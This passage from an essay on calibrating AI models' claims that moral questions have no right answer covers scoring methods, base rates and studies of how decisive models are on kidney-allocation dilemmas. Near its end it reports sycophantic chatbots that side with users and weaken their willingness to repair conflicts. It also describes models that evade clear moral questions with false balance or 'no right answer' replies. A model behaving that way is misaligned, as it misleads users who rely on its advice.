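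### How often philosophers decline to answer

Professional philosophers are less likely to misread such questions. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, they could say that there was no fact of the matter, that they were undecided, or that the question was too unclear to answer. The results given earlier count all of these as "other", so that column is an upper limit on the share who said there was no fact of the matter. The limit is about 5% for first-trimester abortion, 10% for eating meat, and 23% for the standard trolley case. The true rates are probably much lower, because "other" also includes people who were undecided.

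Few of the philosophers declined to take a side even on eating meat, where they were almost evenly divided. They don't treat disagreement among experts as a reason to say that there is no right answer. They may be too confident, though, and a survey that leads with two opposing answers encourages people to pick one.

### Choosing a rate for a model to copy

Suppose a developer wants a model to say that abortion has no right answer about as often as people do. Matching the Princeton students would mean a rate of 78%, while matching the philosophers would mean a rate of no more than 5%. The philosophers considered only the first trimester, but that difference in wording can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Even if everyone gave the same figure, a model that matched it would reflect only how often people claim there is no right answer, not how often that claim is true.

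The data on individual cases are more useful than the overall rates. When people give the same answer nearly every time and hardly ever want to flip a coin, a model that calls the case tied is probably wrong, or needs an unusually good argument. Hesitation is weaker evidence that a case is tied. It can help identify cases that might be, but the model then has to check whether people hesitate because they lack facts, don't want to take responsibility, or are unwilling to let a small advantage decide who lives.

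A user who reads "there is no right answer about who should get the kidney" may take it to mean that nobody knows the answer, as people apparently did with Caesar's wine. A model that means that more knowledge wouldn't settle the question should say so, for example by writing, "Even if we knew everything about these two patients, neither would have the better claim."

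## Calibration when there is no answer key

To say that a model is well calibrated, we have to say what its probabilities should match. For a moral question, the three main candidates are the share of people who give each answer, the judgment that people or experts would reach after careful reflection, and the moral truth. These can differ, so a model can be well calibrated to one but not the others.

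### Matching the votes

Vote shares are the easiest target because researchers can measure them. If a model assigns 70% probability to "A should get the kidney" and 70% of respondents choose A, the model is calibrated to the vote on that question, whether or not A should get the kidney.

The usual way to measure calibration treats the majority's answer as correct and checks whether a model's top answer is correct as often as its confidence implies. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) explain why this fails in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Suppose people split 70% to 30% on each of ten questions, and a model correctly assigns 70% to the majority's answer every time. Its top answer always matches the majority, so the usual method scores it as right ten times out of ten and finds it underconfident by 30 percentage points. To get a perfect result, the model would have to assign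 100%, which would misdescribe opinion on every question.

Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem using pairs of sentences for which a hundred people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A predictor that gave the exact vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25 by the usual method, where 0 is perfect. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task, had an error of 0.14, although its predictions reflected people's judgments much less accurately.

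To fix this, they compare all of a model's probabilities with all of the vote shares on each question. One of their measures adds up the gaps and halves the total. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people will choose A, 30% will choose B and 10% will flip a coin, and the real figures are 40%, 30% and 30%. The gaps are 20, 0 and 20 points, so the error is half of 40, or 20 points.

Measuring how people divide on a moral question takes a lot of respondents. If the public is evenly split and we ask only ten people, their answers will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. Baan and colleagues also warn that researchers have to separate real disagreement from carelessness. And someone has to decide whose answers count, since a model can't match opinion in both Sweden and Nigeria with a single number.

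A model can also match the votes for the wrong reasons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models' probabilities with the shares of people who chose each option in moral scenarios. The models that agreed most often with people's choices were not always the best calibrated. Some small, older models scored well on one measure of calibration, apparently because their probabilities were uncertain in general, not because they distinguished ambiguous scenarios from clear ones. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) collected verdicts and reasons on 500 moral questions. Models often gave the majority's verdict but put different weight on considerations such as harm, promises and what people deserve. That matters for no-answer claims, which depend on how the considerations compare.

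The more basic limitation is that vote shares don't show whether a question has a right answer. A model calibrated to American opinion on interracial marriage would have given a badly wrong answer in 1958 and no clear answer in 1991.

Some researchers try to infer correct answers from annotators' votes. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used more than 250,000 annotations of whether texts express values such as care, fairness or loyalty. Their method estimates how reliable each annotator is and, from that, how likely each label is to be correct. It assumes that there is a correct label and that annotators are right more often than wrong. Those assumptions are fairly reasonable when the question is what a tweet expresses. But if the question were which patient should get the kidney, the method would treat an even split as uncertainty about the right choice, and could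 never treat it as a sign that there isn't one.

### Matching what people would think after reflection

We could instead ask a model to predict what people would conclude if they knew the relevant facts, heard the best arguments and had plenty of time to think. This assumes that reflection generally improves moral judgment, and that there is a fact about where it would lead.

Some philosophers think moral truth can't be completely independent of reflection. Williams discusses the principle that if you have a reason to do something, you could know that the reason justifies doing it, provided your reasoning were improved as far as possible. If the principle is right, no moral truth is hidden from every possible reasoner. Epistemicists, who think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find, would have to reject the principle or make an exception to it.

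Reflection has an advantage over raw votes as a target because it specifies when a no-answer claim would be correct, which is when equally good courses of reflection lead to different answers.

Nobody can run ideal reflection, but researchers could run a modest version of it. They could give 50 people the medical facts and the strongest arguments, let them talk for a weekend, and then ask whether A or B should get the kidney. Before the weekend, a model would state the probabilities that at least 90% would choose A, that at least 90% would choose B, and that neither would happen. Researchers would score those probabilities against the result.

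The panel's verdict would still be only a substitute for an answer key. A divided panel might have agreed with more time, and a unanimous one might have been swayed by one persuasive member. Some of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their opinions as they talked, so even a little reflection can change people's answers, and we don't know when they would settle. Asking experts doesn't remove the problem, because someone must choose the experts. Deciding what counts as good reflection also takes moral judgment. For example, the organisers would have to decide whether the panel should meet the patients' families.

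### Matching the moral truth

If a no-answer claim is about the patients and not about anyone's opinion of them, the right target is the truth about the patients' claims. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure that truth. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare a model's answers with. In their view, researchers who build one for ethics assume *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks and that we can find out what they are. If realism is false, the benchmark has no correct answers to use for scoring.

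LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The data show what players preferred. A company whose car matched those preferences could truthfully say so, but LaCroix and Luccioni object that it might advertise the car as more ethical than its rivals. They would rather talk about values than ethics, because people then have to ask whose values are meant.

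They are right about surveys, but the claim about realism seems too strong. To mark "it is fine to torment the dog" as wrong, a researcher only has to be entitled to judge that it isn't fine. Expressivists and relativists can be entitled to judge that, as realists can. Error theorists can't use the answer key, but they would object in the same way to any parent or judge who calls something wrong.

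LaCroix and Luccioni also repeat an argument that using dilemmas as benchmarks is a mistake because "Moral dilemmas have no right answer, by design." That is a no-answer claim, and the design of a thought experiment can't establish it. A utilitarian thinks you should divert the trolley, and may be right, whatever the inventor of the case intended.

So the truth is a usable target, at least for cases like the dog and the concert ticket. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even where correct answers exist, tests can't cover every rare situation, so a good record on familiar questions may not carry over to unusual ones.

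A developer can use different targets for different kinds of statements a model makes. "About half of people would choose A" should match the votes, while "Neither choice is the right one" should match the truth, or the best available substitute for it. Problems arise when someone checks the second statement against evidence that only shows how people would choose.

### Scoring three possibilities

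Many tests allow only A or B as an answer, so they can't record a model's judgment that neither is right. We can fix this by asking the model for three probabilities: that A is the right choice, that B is, and that there is no single right choice.

The *Brier score*, which comes from weather forecasting, can then measure how far the probabilities were from the outcome. With three outcomes the formula is

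(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + (p₃ − o₃)²,

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to an outcome, and each *o* is 1 if that outcome is the true one and 0 if it isn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

An unsure model rates it likely that a moral question has a right answer but rates no candidate answer above the others, whereas a no-answer model rates it unlikely that a right answer exists.

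| | Unsure model | No-answer model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for A, B and no single right answer | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| Score if A is right | 0.515 | 1.46 |
| Score if B is right | 0.515 | 1.46 |
| Score if there is no single right answer | 1.215 | 0.06 |

For example, if A is right, the unsure model's score is (0.45 − 1)² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.3025 + 0.2025 + 0.01 = 0.515.

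Both models give A and B equal probability. If A and B had been the only options, both models would have given each one 50%, and we couldn't have told the models apart. But only the no-answer model has grounds to claim that the question has no right answer. If the unsure model claimed this, it would be asserting something it rates as 90% likely to be false.

The Brier score also gives a model no reason to misreport its probabilities, because reporting them accurately gives the best (lowest) expected score. If the unsure model reports its real probabilities, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.515 + 0.1 × 1.215, or 0.585. If it copies the no-answer model's report, its expected score is 1.32.

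The unsure model's report is better on average if fewer than 45% of questions like this one lack a right answer, and the no-answer model's is better if more than 45% do.

### Why base rates matter

Suppose a model has a detector for indeterminate questions. It catches 80% of them, and it wrongly flags 10% of the questions that do have a right answer. That sounds quite good. But whether we should believe it when it flags a question depends on the *base rate*, which is how common indeterminate questions are in the first place. Here is what happens with 1,000 questions:

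| | 20 are indeterminate | 300 are indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 16 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 98 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 77% |

When only 20 questions are indeterminate, the other 980 give the detector so many chances to err that its wrong flags far outnumber its correct ones. For 77% of its flags to be correct while it still catches 16 of the 20, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in every 200 questions that have an answer.

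The detector's error rates are invented, but they aren't unusually pessimistic. The models that Skorski and Landowska tested missed 19% of cases and wrongly flagged 16% on average when spotting moral values in text, which is probably an easier task. If a detector of indeterminacy had those rates, about 9% of its flags on questions in the left-hand column would be correct.

Nobody knows which column is more accurate. Two philosophers who disagree about parity could fully agree on how the detector works and still disagree about whether to trust its results.

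The base rate also depends on who is asking, since people may consult a chatbot mostly when they are torn. A detector could therefore look worse in testing than in use if the test cases are mostly clear, and better if they come from a philosopher's collection of close cases.

### The right rate on the wrong questions

A model can say that questions have no right answer exactly as often as it should and still be wrong about which ones. Suppose a model picks 300 of the 1,000 questions at random and says that they have no right answer. Its overall rate is correct, because 300 of the questions are indeterminate, but only about 90 of its claims are true, and it misses about 210 indeterminate questions. The detector's overall rate is slightly too high, at 310 flags, but 240 of those flags are correct.

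Something similar happened when Baan and colleagues applied *temperature scaling* to RoBERTa. This common technique uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The calibration error, by the usual measure, fell from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average gap between the model's probabilities and people's votes on individual questions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaled model made fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

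A developer has to look at which moral questions a model says have no right answer, not just how many, to know whether a change has improved those claims.

### How sure is sure enough?

A model that thinks a question is probably indeterminate still has to decide whether to say so outright. That depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the probability that the question has no single right answer. Let *F* be the cost of making a no-answer claim that is false, and *M* the cost of failing to make one that is true. The expected cost of speaking is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × *M*. Speaking is the better choice when

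*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 80% if a false claim is four times as bad as a missed one, and 95% if it is nineteen times as bad.

For the parent with a spare concert ticket, neither mistake would do much harm, so a model might need to be only a little over 50% confident that the question has no right answer before saying so. The threshold should be much higher for someone deciding whether to have an abortion or turn off a relative's life support, because wrongly saying that there is no right answer could do grave harm. A model can therefore be equally confident that two questions have no right answer and reasonably say so about only one of them.

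How much is lost when the model holds back depends on what it says instead. Picking a side could lose a lot, but the model can usually say "I'm not sure", or "I think there's probably no right answer here, though I could be wrong". Those replies lose little, so *M* is often small and the threshold for a flat assertion is high. They might lose more when the user is a man who has spent years blaming himself for visiting one dying parent and not the other. If there really was no right choice, a chatbot that will say only that it isn't sure fails to tell him something he badly needs to hear.

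The harm a mistake would do should affect what a model asserts, but not its probabilities. If a developer lowers a model's probability that a moral question has no right answer because a mistake would be serious, the number is no longer an estimate of how likely that is, and nobody can check it against anything.

### When moral theories balance out

A model might get its probabilities by dividing its confidence among rival moral theories. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that someone whose confidence is divided this way should, by default, maximise *expected choiceworthiness* when the theories' verdicts can go on a common scale. To calculate an option's expected choiceworthiness, you multiply the strength of the reasons for it according to each theory by your credence in that theory (your confidence in it, from 0 to 1), then add up the results.

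Here is a kidney example with invented numbers:

| | Theory on which years matter most (credence 0.5) | Theory on which dependants matter most (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Give it to B | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Although the options come out level, one patient has the stronger claim on each of these theories, so a model with these credences should be certain that the question has a right answer. It should assign a probability of 0.5 to each patient being the right choice and 0 to there being no right answer.

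To work out how likely it is that there is no right answer, the model should add up its credence in the theories that imply this. With a credence of 0.45 in each of the theories above and 0.10 in a theory on which the two claims are incomparable, it would be the unsure model from the Brier example. It would need a credence of 0.80 in the incomparability theory to be the no-answer model.

A small change in credence can also break a tie. If credence in the theory about years rises from 0.50 to 0.51, A moves ahead by 7.06 to 6.94. Williams describes the same effect in a choice between raising money for the homeless and for the arts. If someone's exact credences made the two equal in expected value, an extra penny for either charity would decide the choice, but people who are torn between the charities don't find that a penny helps.

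MacAskill and colleagues distinguish what is *right* from what is *appropriate* given your uncertainty. In one of their cases, Susan is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. She has three options. Two would each be permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and the third would be slightly wrong on both. They think the third is the appropriate choice even though Susan is certain that it is wrong, because it avoids the risk of doing something terrible. If an option can be the only appropriate one without being right, two options can be equally appropriate when only one is right.

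Their argument against simply following the most likely theory also applies to scoring. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in one theory and 0.6 in utilitarianism, then notices that utilitarianism comes in two versions and gives each 0.3. The other theory is now the most likely, although nothing relevant has changed. The same could happen to a claim that a question has no answer. If a model gives A 0.3, B 0.2 and indeterminacy 0.5, indeterminacy is the most likely. But if the test lists exact ties, parity, incomparability, vagueness and strict dilemmas separately, and the model splits the 0.5 evenly among them, each gets 0.1 and A appears to be the most likely.

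### How confident should you be in an indeterminate claim?

Suppose a model is sure that the kidney case is vague, so that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that A has the stronger claim. Philosophers disagree about how confident the model should then be that A has the stronger claim, though 50% might seem the obvious answer.

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, thinks it should be close to zero, and so should the model's confidence that A does *not* have the stronger claim. On his account, your credence in a claim should equal the probability that it is determinately true. Your credences in the claim and its denial can then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall measures how far you think the matter is indeterminate. The unsure model would have 0.45 in each, with a shortfall of 0.10. The no-answer model would have 0.10 in each, with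 a shortfall of 0.80. (This covers only vagueness. If the patients' claims were exactly equal, "A has the stronger claim" would simply be false.)

Field still gives a credence of 1 to the statement that A either has the stronger claim or doesn't. This is odd, because in ordinary probability two exclusive possibilities can't both be very unlikely if it is certain that one or the other is true. He accepts the oddity because he thinks it is misguided even to speculate about a question with no determinate answer, and he wants a kind of belief that reflects this.

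Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, examines a rival view on which your credence in a vague claim should match the proportion of *sharpenings*, or acceptable ways of making it precise, that make it true. In the earlier example, A would gain three more years than B, and B's dependants should outweigh somewhere between two and five years. A has the stronger claim if the figure is below three, which covers a third of that range. On this view, the model should therefore be about 33% confident that A has the stronger claim and 67% confident that B does, while being certain that the matter is indeterminate. A listener who heard only those two numbers would think that the model was leaning towards B and that more evidence might help. The numbers also depend on how we measure the sharpenings, and Williams admits that any measure is likely to be controversial.

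Williams later develops a view on which the model shouldn't compromise. In *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, Williams (2011) imagines a patch of colour in a bag, with a 50% chance that it is clearly red and a 50% chance that it is on the border of red. You should be 100% confident that the patch is red on a sharpening that counts the borderline shade as red, and 50% confident on one that doesn't. A compromise of 75% is wrong on both sharpenings, so Williams concludes that it is definitely wrong.

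This affects what to do as well as what to believe. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, represents your state of mind as a set of credences, one for each sharpening, and considers two rules for acting on it. One permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. Under the other, you choose at random, in proportion to the sharpenings that favour each option, which would give A the kidney a third of the time in the example above. Neither rule permits an option that isn't best on any sharpening, such as Susan's cautious choice. According to MacAskill and colleagues, she should hedge if she doesn't know whether the chimpanzee's welfare matters. But if it is indeterminate whether it matters, and she knows everything else, both rules forbid her to hedge. A chatbot that confused uncertainty with indeterminacy could therefore give her bad advice even if it described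 the arguments on both sides accurately.

Because of this dispute, a single number such as "50% that A has the stronger claim" is hard to interpret or score. The AI might give it because it doesn't know which claim is stronger, or because it takes a particular view of how confident to be in a borderline case. Asking separately for the probability that the question is indeterminate avoids most of this difficulty, since philosophers who disagree about how confident to be in A can still agree on that probability.

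Some of the difficulty remains. Field points out that a man may be neither definitely rich, nor definitely not rich, nor definitely a borderline case, and he thinks many real situations are like this. If the kidney case is one of them, it is unclear whether it belongs under "no single right answer", and no score based on the three outcomes would be clearly correct. A tester could leave such cases out, but would first have to recognise them.

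## Models that are too certain

Most experiments on overcertain models measure how consistently a model repeats an answer, which is only a rough guide to how certain the model is. A chatbot choosing which of two patients gets a kidney may pick patient A every time because it is certain that A has the stronger claim, or it may rate A's claim only slightly stronger and pick A because it has to pick someone.

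### Sixty runs through fourteen cases

Dickerson and colleagues tested nine models released in 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose which of two patients should get a kidney in 14 cases that McElfresh and colleagues had already put to people. In nine cases the patients differed in one respect (age, drinking or number of dependants), and in the other five they differed in more than one. Each model went through the series 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

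Over the 14 cases, 17.31% of people's answers went against the more popular patient. The eight models with a published figure departed from their own usual choices less often, from 0.24% of answers for Llama 3.3 70B (two out of 840) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (52 out of 840).

One of the cases is similar to the choice between A and B. An 18-year-old with no dependants and a 32-year-old with two both need the kidney, and neither drinks.

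| Model | Chose the 18-year-old | Chose the 32-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3% | 97% |

(The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the published results for it seem to list the cases in a different order.)

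GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were both almost perfectly consistent, but they chose different patients. One of them is therefore wrong nearly every time, unless there is no right choice, in which case their consistency isn't evidence about which patient to choose.

The models' preferences also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. When each case had a fresh conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in five of the 14 cases, and every other model except Gemini 2.5 Pro switched in at least one. All the switches were in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependants.

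Some models behaved as if they had a fixed order of priorities. In a further test with eight patient profiles, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally favoured youth too but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. A model with a strict order of priorities will treat a case as close only if the patients are equal on its top priority.

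Results from other dilemmas vary more. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports on choices between many people and few, young and old, and high status and low. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 100 runs in 64% of the settings, while Mistral Large did so in only 33%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, larger models tend to match people's overall preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, but apply them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way.

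### One adviser and a crowd

One objection to comparing repeated runs of one model with a group of people is that the people have different values, and a single adviser doesn't have to reproduce their disagreements. We wouldn't think better of a doctor for recommending A to five families and B to a sixth to match a poll.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating the model as a population. They think the relevant question is whether the model's answers across all queries match the spread of human judgments, because hospitals and apps query a single system repeatedly.

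This is a good reason to care about the combined effect of a model's answers, but it doesn't show that the model should vary its verdicts. A model that randomly picked A five times in six would roughly match the crowd, yet each user would see one verdict and no sign of disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes matching how often people give each answer from showing the range of views they hold. A model can show that range in every conversation without changing its verdict.

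A fairer comparison is with one person who answers the same question repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial cases around 10–18% of the time. On the five cases where the patients differed in more than one respect, DeepSeek-R1 departed from its usual answer about 11% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B less than 1%. The two studies used different pairs, so only a large gap means much. Llama 3.3 70B still looks much more rigid than a person, but DeepSeek-R1 doesn't.

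Someone can give the same answer every time and still have a lot of doubt. If they think there is a 51% chance that patient A has the stronger claim, and they must name a patient, they can sensibly name A every time.

### Offering a coin flip

The part of the kidney study that let the models decline to choose is therefore more telling. People often flipped a coin when they had the option, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more than the other models.

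The models might simply have disliked the phrase "flip a coin", so the researchers tried other options in its place:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash responded somewhat differently to different wordings, but the models still rarely chose to flip a coin. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, had little effect on most of them. At the highest temperature, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped coins almost every time, but much of what they wrote was gibberish.

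The objection about crowds doesn't apply to this evidence, because an individual can choose to flip a coin. The evidence doesn't prove that the models were too certain in every case, since people also flip coins to avoid responsibility, and some of the 14 cases may have had a right answer. But the models had a way to express doubt and rarely used it, even when other models confidently chose the other patient.

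### Teaching models to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to train the hesitation into four smaller open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 14B). They trained them on the first 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested how well the models predicted each person's last ten.

The models improved at predicting whether someone would choose patient A, choose patient B or flip a coin. Qwen 3 14B did best, going from 45% to 66% correct, about the same as a small neural network trained only on these decisions. All four models also started to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

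Part of this failure was unavoidable. Some people flip coins much more readily than others, but the training examples described only the patients, so the models had no information about the person deciding. A fairer test would be whether the models flipped most often on the kinds of case where the largest share of people did.

The researchers also tried giving larger models 20 of a person's earlier decisions in the prompt, without further training. This barely helped, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48% to 44%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 76%, so the person's habits could be learned from them.

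### When choosing at random is a confident answer

Newer models seem to have given the opposite result. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. The newest came out in April 2026, so the results don't cover later models. The two patients were identical except that Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs, and had stopped after the diagnosis. Both now had the same prospects.

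Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and about 29% chose to decide randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. Rewording the option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no real difference, so wording doesn't explain the contrast with the earlier study. Hosseini and colleagues think the scenario explains it, because the patients differ only in a way that most models don't act on.

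These models rated the unfairness of deciding based on B's behaviour at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, where people averaged 3.9. In the written reasoning available for some models, those that judged B highly responsible but still chose at random usually acknowledged that responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. In effect, the models were taking a moral position rather than hesitating. They held that past smoking shouldn't count, and it follows that the patients are tied.

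That position may be correct, but people disagree about it, and most of the models acted on it in nearly every trial. So a high rate of coin flips doesn't show that a model is cautious, since it may be as certain about the coin flip as GPT-4o was about the 18-year-old. Among the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to A almost every time and never chose at random, and GPT-5.4 mini chose B in about a fifth of trials.

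### Random wavering and recognised ambiguity

Researchers have tested how models handle unclear moral questions since at least 2023, when Scherrer, Shi and colleagues published *MoralChoice*. It contains 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones, in which both actions break some moral rule. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which reuses the scenarios, gives the example of whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. In 2023, many models were close to 50–50 between the two actions in the ambiguous scenarios.

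Later models are more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* covers 22 models and 302 of the ambiguous scenarios, with 60 answers per scenario from each model. In one scenario, you can save a group of hostages only by killing the leader of the gang that holds them. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, was often undecided about such cases. Larger and newer models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.1 usually firmly favored one option, most often the one that didn't break the moral rule at stake. The researchers queried the commercial models in November 2025.

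Caution may explain some of this trend. The study includes only scenarios in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the rule in question, so a model that has learned to avoid breaking rules will look decisive whether or not it detects the dilemma.

A model that is often near 50–50 hasn't necessarily recognised that a question is hard, either. The researchers compared the models with 132 people on 20 scenarios. People split 70–30 or closer on 60% of the scenarios, and Llama 2 7B and an early version of Mistral 7B did so about as often. But when the researchers sorted each scenario by whether opinion was for breaking the rule, against it or close to even, these two models matched people on only six or seven of the 20. The models were close to even largely on different scenarios from the ones that divided people, so their uncertainty looks like noise.

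Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, was evenly divided on half of the scenarios and agreed with people on nine. The researchers say it mirrors human hesitation, but it agreed with people on only two or three more scenarios than the noisy models did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, on 13 scenarios. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were fairly evenly divided on no more than a fifth of the scenarios. Also, a split among the 132 people, who were mostly young and European, shows that they disagreed but doesn't show that any of them hesitated.

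Decisive models can still be easily swayed. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were among the more decisive models on the original scenarios, yet they often reversed their verdicts after the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule or described the victims' distress. Those details arguably matter morally, and they swayed people too. It is more worrying when irrelevant details change a verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that incidental emotional context can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in low-ambiguity scenarios. A model whose verdict depends on irrelevant text has poor grounds for certainty, even if it gives the same answer every time it gets the same prompt.

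### Where the certainty might come from

One suspect is training on a single correct label. Suppose 70 of 100 people would give the kidney to A. A model that learns to predict all 100 answers does best by giving A a probability *p* that minimises

−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* is 0.7. If the dataset keeps only the majority's answer, the quantity to minimise is −log *p*, and the model does best by giving A a probability of 1. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the certainty in commercial chatbots comes from such datasets. The fine-tuning experiment offers indirect support, since models that had never flipped a coin began to do so once the training answers included coin flips.

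Raters may also reward decisiveness. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are so decisive probably because training on people's preferences penalises noncommittal answers. The study didn't vary how those models were trained, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The best evidence comes from a Google DeepMind experiment that replaced human raters with an AI judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged best. During training, it came to write "must" and "should" more often and qualify its claims less.

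After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, down from 14.3%. The share of indirect replies to people seeking advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But the model also became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables (53.4% correct, down from 56.5%) and more inclined to accept a user's framing of a situation. So a reward for good arguments can make a model more decisive without making it better at ethics. However, this was one small model judged by a copy of itself, and human raters might reward something else. The training also made the model slightly more likely to recognise that a scenario was ambiguous (19.1% of the time, up from 16.0%), so a model can become more decisive without becoming worse at recognising hard cases.

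The third possible explanation is a general narrowing of a model's answers after pretraining. A pretrained model has learned from people who favour A and people who favour B, and can continue a text either way. If raters then prefer an answer that favours A in 55% of comparisons, the model earns the most reward by favouring A every time. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, which limits this effect but may not remove it.

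The evidence here is only suggestive. Three of the 22 models in the context-sensitivity study share a pretrained base, Mistral 7B, and two of them, Zephyr and OpenHermes, gave answers near 50–50 less often than the third, Mistral's own early chat version. Later training must have made the difference. OpenHermes had learned only from example answers, so training on ratings can't be the whole explanation. But all 22 models had gone through some training as assistants, so we would also need to test the pretrained versions to see how much narrower their answers had become.

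### What confident advice can do

In a 2026 *Science* paper cited by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict. This is good evidence that a brief conversation with a model can change how people behave in moral disputes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of certainty, because a sycophantic chatbot also takes the user's side. A confident chatbot that told users to apologise might have had the opposite effect.

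How far people defer to a model is also unclear. Hosseini and colleagues cite studies in which people rated models' moral advice above that of professional ethicists, while Dickerson and colleagues mention evidence that people may discount a decision they believe an AI made. They worry that models that rarely express indecision will lead users into decisions where a person would have stopped to think. This is plausible, but the kidney experiments didn't test it, since no one in them received a model's advice.

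Confident advice can also make a decision harder to contest. Suppose a hospital uses a model that outputs only a recommendation to give A the kidney. B's family may never learn that many people would have chosen B, or that the answer depended on how much weight dependants should have, and they would need those facts to object. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that such systems show several defensible recommendations, identify whose values they represent, and record when they decline to choose. Their argument is based on what a fair procedure requires, and the study didn't measure whether families lose appeals this way.

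A model's certainty matters more when many people consult it. If a million people asked different friends about a case on which opinion divides 60–40, about 400,000 of them would hear the less popular answer. If they all asked a model that gives one answer 97% of the time, only about 30,000 would hear the other one. This does no harm when the answer is clearly right, as when a model says that tormenting the dog is wrong. But on the choice between the 18-year-old and the 32-year-old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash would give nearly everyone opposite answers, so the advice people received would depend mainly on which model they asked.

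## Models that wrongly say there is no answer

Suppose you ask a chatbot, "My flatmate lent me £200 when I lost my job. I'm earning again, and he hasn't mentioned it. Do I have to pay him back?" If you can afford to and the money wasn't a gift, this is a clear case. A model that had learned to avoid taking sides might still give any of these replies:

- **Declining to give a view:** "I'd rather not tell you what to do, but I can help you think it through."
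- **Listing considerations without weighing them:** "He trusted you with the money and may need it. On the other hand, he hasn't asked for it, and you're only just back on your feet."
- **Making a no-answer claim:** "There's no right or wrong answer here. It comes down to what feels right for you."

Only the no-answer claim denies that you owe the money. A model that declines to give a view leaves the matter open, and you can still press it for one. The list is harder to judge. Each sentence in it could be true, but the list creates a *false balance* because it gives equal space to considerations of unequal weight, and most readers will assume that equal space means roughly equal weight.

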